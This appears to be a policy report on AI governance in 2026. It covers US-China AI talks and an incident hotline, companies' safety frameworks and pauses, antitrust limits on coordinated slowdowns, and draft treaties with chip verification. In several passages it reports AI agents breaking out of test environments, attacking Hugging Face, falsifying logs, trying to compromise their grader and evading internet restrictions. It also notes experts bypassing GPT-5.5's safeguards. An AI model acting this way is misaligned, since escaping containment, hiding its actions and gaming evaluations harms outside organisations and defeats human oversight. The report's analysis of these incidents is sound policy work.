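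By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, safety was one of seven themes, alongside skills, energy efficiency and economic growth. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration. They agreed that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important", and favoured voluntary measures led by industry. Companies promised more than 250 billion dollars for AI infrastructure, and venture capital firms promised about 20 billion.

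Money probably explains part of this change. A host government can present investment as an achievement of its summit, whereas a threshold for dangerous models imposes a rule on its companies. The longer guest list must also have mattered. Most of the newer participants have no company building frontier AI (the most capable general systems), and they have more reason to fear being shut out of the technology than losing control of it. Putting access first is sensible for them, but it makes these summits an unlikely place to negotiate limits. Poirier and Hoffman similarly found that treaties tended to achieve less when more countries negotiated them.

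### The United Nations and the call for red lines

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews the evidence on AI but does not tell governments what to do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue was due to hold its first full meeting in Geneva that July. Its rules provide for a summary by the co-chairs but no binding decisions. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI.

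The panel could still be useful if rival governments trusted it enough to narrow their disagreement about the danger. But it would have to persuade the United States, which voted against it.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, made a more ambitious proposal. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on *red lines*, which are uses or behaviours of AI that every country would ban, such as giving an AI command of nuclear weapons or letting a system copy itself without human control. The same week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. As the deadline approached, governments were not close to agreeing on red lines.

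American diplomats have had more success arguing against new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported on 1 September that the United States would press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create any. A day later all the members endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles, which are not binding, favour separate rules for each industry over a new AI regulator and call on governments to consider what is lost when useful products are delayed. G20 leaders were due to adopt them formally in December at Trump's golf club in Florida.

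China endorsed the principles too, but a few weeks later its foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, journalists asked the ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles or divide countries by ideology, according to the news site Jiemian. Nobody has proposed a rule yet, but the two leading AI powers already disagree about which countries should take part in talks.

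### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The table lists the main steps in the talks between the US and Chinese governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng have led the talks since May 2026.

| Meeting | What people said | What the governments agreed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Both sides called the talks "constructive" | Nothing specific | No second round for two years |
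| Lima, November 2024 | – | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No public rules or checks |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent: talks could start in four to eight weeks | To hold a dialogue on AI | First session about 18 weeks later |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump: no "putting on brakes" | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | A further round planned for November |
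| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi: AI must always stay under human control | Closer cooperation on AI, by China's account | No major breakthrough announced |

The Geneva meeting took place six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold it. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American limits on technology exports. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement or project, and compares it to setting up the table. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude from the meeting that each delegation should pair senior officials with real technical experts.

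Biden and Xi easily agreed on their Lima statement on nuclear weapons because neither country wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The statement covers less than it may seem to, because an officer might make the final decision but rely on an AI to detect incoming missiles. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 showed how much depends on that warning. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. He suggests setting detailed red lines instead and asking Britain, France and Russia to join, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

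Formal talks on AI risk then stopped until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By then there was a more concrete reason to resume them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the newest American models had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Semafor reports that Bessent told CNBC the aim was to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda, so the two governments had not publicly agreed on what to discuss.

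Bessent and He held the first session in New York on 20 September, four days before the presidents met in Washington. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Being part of the trade consultations gives the talks powerful sponsors but ties them to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

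Each government then published its own account of the Washington summit. China listed eight results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI seventh. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), matches it on substance. Both describe a dialogue about risks and benefits, a further meeting in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents. But the White House called the subject "super intelligence" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, while China's list uses "AI" throughout.

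Trump prefers "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The change could cause trouble in a negotiation, since an agreement to restrain superintelligence could mean a ban on machines far beyond human ability or, in the White House's sense, rules for every chatbot. "Strategic stability" causes a similar problem because the United States and China both say they want it but define it differently, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* explains.

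On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the new dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings and that the incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly. He also expected the two countries to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is broader than his stated aim in May of keeping models from terrorists, which addresses only one kind of misuse. Testing before release might catch a dangerous model early.

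Chinese officials had described a somewhat different agenda to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In the account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the first task is to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is to decide which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. The third is to give China a full part in the discussion and bring in more countries. Bessent's published remarks did not mention a penalty for failing to report an incident.

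When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the White House had not yet published an account to confirm it when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

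The two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Setting a date shows that both still wanted to talk, but not that they met or agreed on anything. Three days before, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, was still urging them to make their next topic what developers must do before releasing a system.

### What an incident channel needs

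If AI agents built by an American company broke into a Chinese power grid during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers. A channel between the two governments would let Washington quickly say that it was an accident and help to stop it. Something similar happened in July, when nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

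Washington would have to learn of an AI incident before it could tell Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country needs a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents. California has required such reports since January 2026, but it generally gives companies 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. China requires many network operators to report serious security incidents within hours, though its officials wrote those rules for hacking and outages. A deadline also helps only once the company understands what has happened. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

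The governments must also decide how serious an incident has to be before they notify each other. Triolo suggests that they could do so when an agent gains unauthorised access to a website in either country. That would catch trouble early but might produce so many notices that officials stop reading them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The harmed country may already be planning its response by the time that threshold is met. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line.

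Those people need technical knowledge and the authority to wake a minister. Norway's 1995 rocket warning failed because it never reached the right people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need institutions that can define risk thresholds and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It expects this to take at least one to two years.

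A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards (UA.News, *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). Their defence officials began working on crisis communication again on 2 and 3 November 2026. A government that cuts a hotline to show anger loses it when an accident is most likely to look like an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want the two countries to talk regularly.

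Even a prompt notice that an incident was an accident helps only if the other government believes it. Suppose a cyberattack disables American hospitals, and Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that China did it on purpose. Suppose China would send a notice after 90% of real accidents, but would also send a false one after half of its deliberate attacks. A notice then lowers the estimated chance of a deliberate attack to about 19%, while silence raises it to about 68%. If China sent a false notice after every deliberate attack, a notice would leave the estimate at about 32%, so it would not reassure Washington.

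A convincing notice therefore has to contain something an attacker would not want to give away, such as the agents' logs or a way to shut them down. But those details can also reveal how a company's model works or which security flaw the model exploited. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspections, but it is milder here because a notice can be limited to one accident.

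### Chips and suspicion

Advanced AI needs specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to send them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

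Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain chips. An American official can consistently want both chip restrictions and AI talks, because slowing a rival and preventing accidents with it are separate goals. A Chinese official might understandably suspect that slowing China is the real goal. But the new rule did not stop the summit, and the two sides kept planning the November talks. Export controls have so far limited what the two sides can discuss more than they have given either side a reason to stop talking.

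Experts disagree about whether the talks should cover chip export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude them so that a trade dispute cannot derail a modest exchange on safety. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would make them central, and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes his view and quotes Triolo's warning that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft will make technical talks harder. Mallaby's bargain would offer China something it wants, but the United States could not easily recover chips it had already sold if China broke its promise.

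Each side also suspects the other's motives for talking. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Trump wanted AI on the September agenda because he feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. Another state-linked account accused Washington of using safety limits to control the technology. Trump told reporters that unnamed people "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

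Trump put the US lead at a year or more and said he did not want to share it. Chan thinks this confidence is one reason Trump agreed to the talks. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state far enough ahead may prefer to pause, but Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion. China has not offered to slow down either. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027. The target is for using AI rather than building the most powerful systems, but it gives little sign that China plans to wait.

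### Help or cover

Supporters of the talks mostly expect limited benefits from them. AI can cause a crisis that neither government wants, and Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, warns that rivals could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. A channel for communicating about accidents, like the nuclear hotline, needs little trust. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. A shared view of the danger would also make any later agreement easier to reach.

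Sceptics reply that a dialogue could backfire, because a rival can use it to look responsible, press for more chips or learn how the other side protects its models, while its own laboratories carry on as before. The Soviet Union used the ban on biological weapons as cover in a similar way. Either side can make this charge against the other, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists that China will not be "folded passively" into rules that the United States sets alone.

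So far the talks seem to have done less damage than sceptics fear. The Soviet Union benefited from the germ weapons ban because the United States had already given up its own. Neither side has given up anything comparable in the AI talks, so neither has gained much cover. For now, the larger risk may be that politicians at home point to a dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the danger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. If the talks moved on to limits, the sceptics would have a much stronger case, because a country that stopped while its rival secretly continued might never catch up.

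## Coordination between AI companies

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, and in 2026 two of them independently stopped some of their training after serious accidents. As of December 2026, no two frontier AI companies are known to have agreed to slow down together, and in the United States such an agreement might be illegal.

### Promises and scores

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to rate all sixteen on public evidence that they had kept their promises. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was 52%. Companies scored worst on securing model weights,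 the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good security but prefer not to describe it, so the scores partly measure openness. But rivals have little reason to match a company's promise if they can't see whether the company is keeping it.

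At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies (later twenty) promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold they had set. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would accept or said which capabilities would make it pause.

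These grades assess documents rather than behaviour, and the criteria come from industries with much longer experience of managing danger. Still, if a company never says what would make it stop, nobody can tell whether it has broken a promise to stop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the Future of Life Institute's grades for 2025, which are no better. On plans for existential safety, the best of seven companies got a D and five got an F.

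In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. Google said it was keeping those promises.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, say publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

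A conditional promise can help in an assurance game. But these clauses only let a company become less careful when a rival is careless, without committing it to become more careful when a rival improves. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that one will drop a safeguard, and the others could then cite that as a reason to do the same.

Anthropic defended its clause by arguing that it would add little danger once a rival had created the same danger. That is plausible for misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from one model gains little from a second. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because two systems that might each escape are roughly twice as dangerous as one.

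Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. It removed that pledge in February 2026 and now promises to delay only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were rushing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that its tests often did not clearly show whether a model had become dangerous, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

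Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told *Time* he worried that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A pause by one company achieves less than a pause by all, as Anthropic says, but it may still achieve something, as it did in Gan's model. The old pledge was most valuable when stopping would let a rival get ahead, the situation Anthropic now treats as an exception.

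### Accidents and pauses

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could exploit software flaws. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. They also tried to compromise the system grading them.

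On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got out of cybersecurity tests and into the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had also gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| Company and month | What it stopped | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
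| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

All four pauses were unilateral, and neither company made a pause conditional on the other's. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

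The pauses show that a company will stop valuable work after its own accident. They provide less evidence about whether it would stop because of a danger all developers share, before anything had gone wrong.

### The call to slow down together

In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies and other researchers urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

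On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

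Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

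Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised the same access, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's is the clearest case so far of one company's restraint prompting another's, but it covered the only step that requires no agreement and slows nobody down.

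Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not address how fast they develop AI.

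### Evaluators at work

Outside evaluators have begun work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

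| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on biological and chemical weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
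| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A pacing agreement would need that check most. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators can see. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it may publicly explain the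 limits of its work, which would at least let readers know what it could not examine.

Dismissals at OpenAI could also discourage other employees from speaking openly. The company fired three employees around the start of October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and an outsider can't easily tell who is right.

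Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying its third evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, although Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody should evaluate a lab they have other significant business with.

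Access doesn't help much without enough people to use it. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

An AI company may slow development on its own, but rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal in themselves, whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

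Under antitrust law, an agreement to improve AI more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight's lawyers say the wording would matter. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" is much riskier legally than a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. But pacing requires the first kind of agreement.

A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics barred competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous. Companies that break antitrust law face heavy fines, their executives can go to prison, and injured customers or competitors can sue for three times their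 losses.

US antitrust law already allows much cooperation on safety. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it. They distinguished this from sharing prices, costs or business plans. Rivals can also publish safety research and jointly lobby for a law that would slow all of them. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk. A release date or a limit on training is closer to a business plan than to an attack signature, so the 2014 statement gives companies little assurance that they could legally agree on either.

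The proposed solutions differ a good deal in scope:

- Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have sought a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.
- Some senators tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.
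- The Justice Department could issue new guidance, or review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would object.
- An existing law on joint research lowers the damages that partners may have to pay, but it was written to help companies do research together, not to help them do less of it.

Officials from both parties are sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. His argument is more convincing for sharing information than for agreeing to slow down. Companies could easily test the law by submitting a specific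 plan to the department for review, and its current antitrust chief has offered to meet any lab with a concern.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Many critics suspect that pacing AI development would mainly protect the companies already in front. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei is asking for slower development while his own company is in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that rules would drive out new companies that can't afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, said a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

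These critics have identified a real conflict of interest, but that conflict doesn't show the danger is invented. Amodei asked the Senate for testing and auditing rules in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. A limit that applied only to the most capable systems would also spare most start-ups. It would still hurt a company trying to overtake the leaders, so the government, not the leaders, should set it.

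A slowdown might also give the lead to someone else. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said its newest model was three to six months behind the best, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If so, American companies that took the extra year or two Amodei wants could lose their lead within a year. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might slow down too, but nobody knows by how much. To protect the American lead, Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. China has little reason to join a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

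Others object that voluntary restraint can't last. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around all the safeguards on GPT-5.5 in just six hours of expert testing. OpenAI released the model after saying it had fixed the problem, although the institute had not been able to verify the final version. *Transformer* concluded that no company should make such decisions alone. California now requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but each company still writes its own framework.

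Amodei has moved towards this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

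## Proposed agreements to limit advanced AI and how they would be checked

A law of the kind Amodei wants would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so researchers have drafted agreements that governments could sign. No government has adopted any of them. They are design studies, which can show what an agreement would need but not that it would work.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

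One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about losing control of AI. It proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades.

The draft would ban new training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller ones would need no permission. The ban is stricter than a freeze, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models but could not retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that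 before the system is trained.

Members would also have to declare every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models, but only at monitored sites. The treaty text gives members 120 days to move every such group to these sites, though the accompanying plan allows about two years for the smallest.

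Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join, as the ozone treaty's trade rules did. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres. Under the draft, members would agree not to retaliate for a justified strike, but countries that never signed would not be bound by this. The evidence used to justify a strike could also be wrong, as it was in Iraq in 2003.

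Enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because striking either would mean attacking a nuclear power. A surprise inspection would need the consent of an Executive Council that at first consists of only those two countries, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious but would not prove a violation, and the other country would have to rely on its spies.

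Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for this and sketch one possible route:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems each year and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They test ways of checking chips and negotiate limits.
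4. The treaty takes effect, and researchers use the time to work on safety.
5. The world builds superintelligence once the main problems have solutions.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are discussing belongs to the second stage.

### When the limits should end

Treaties have different purposes, and a treaty's purpose should affect how it ends. START I cut existing weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted both existing and future warships, and the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to study the ozone layer before they agreed on limits. An AI agreement might aim to prevent a loss of control, keep terrorists from getting help with a pathogen, or protect jobs. Governments could achieve one of these aims years before the others.

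*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed these and other major treaties and found that none defines a goal that would end the treaty once met. The obvious conditions for relaxing an AI limit all have problems. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race. If the limit ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident. Accident-free years under the limit would also be little evidence of what would happen without it.

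Progress in safety research comes closest to the real concern, but it is hard to measure. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on these, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests, for example if a non-member was about to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

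The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. If countries disagreed, the limits in Finke's plan would lapse, so one reluctant power could restart the race. The draft's limits would stay until both the United States and China agreed to relax them, so either could keep them in place long after the danger had passed.

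### Counting chips and finding data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide checking into three tasks: tracking new chips, making sure monitored chips follow the rules, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to watch.

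Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's 20 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies should do better. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records would not show where those chips went.

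Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates for sites of different sizes.

| Chips (in H100s) | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | Planned start of monitoring | Usefulness of satellites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
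| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the treaty in less than two weeks, and satellites could easily miss it. However, the draft sets its limit well below the level that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous with 2025 methods. The same site would need 32 years to complete a training run a thousand times larger than the limit.

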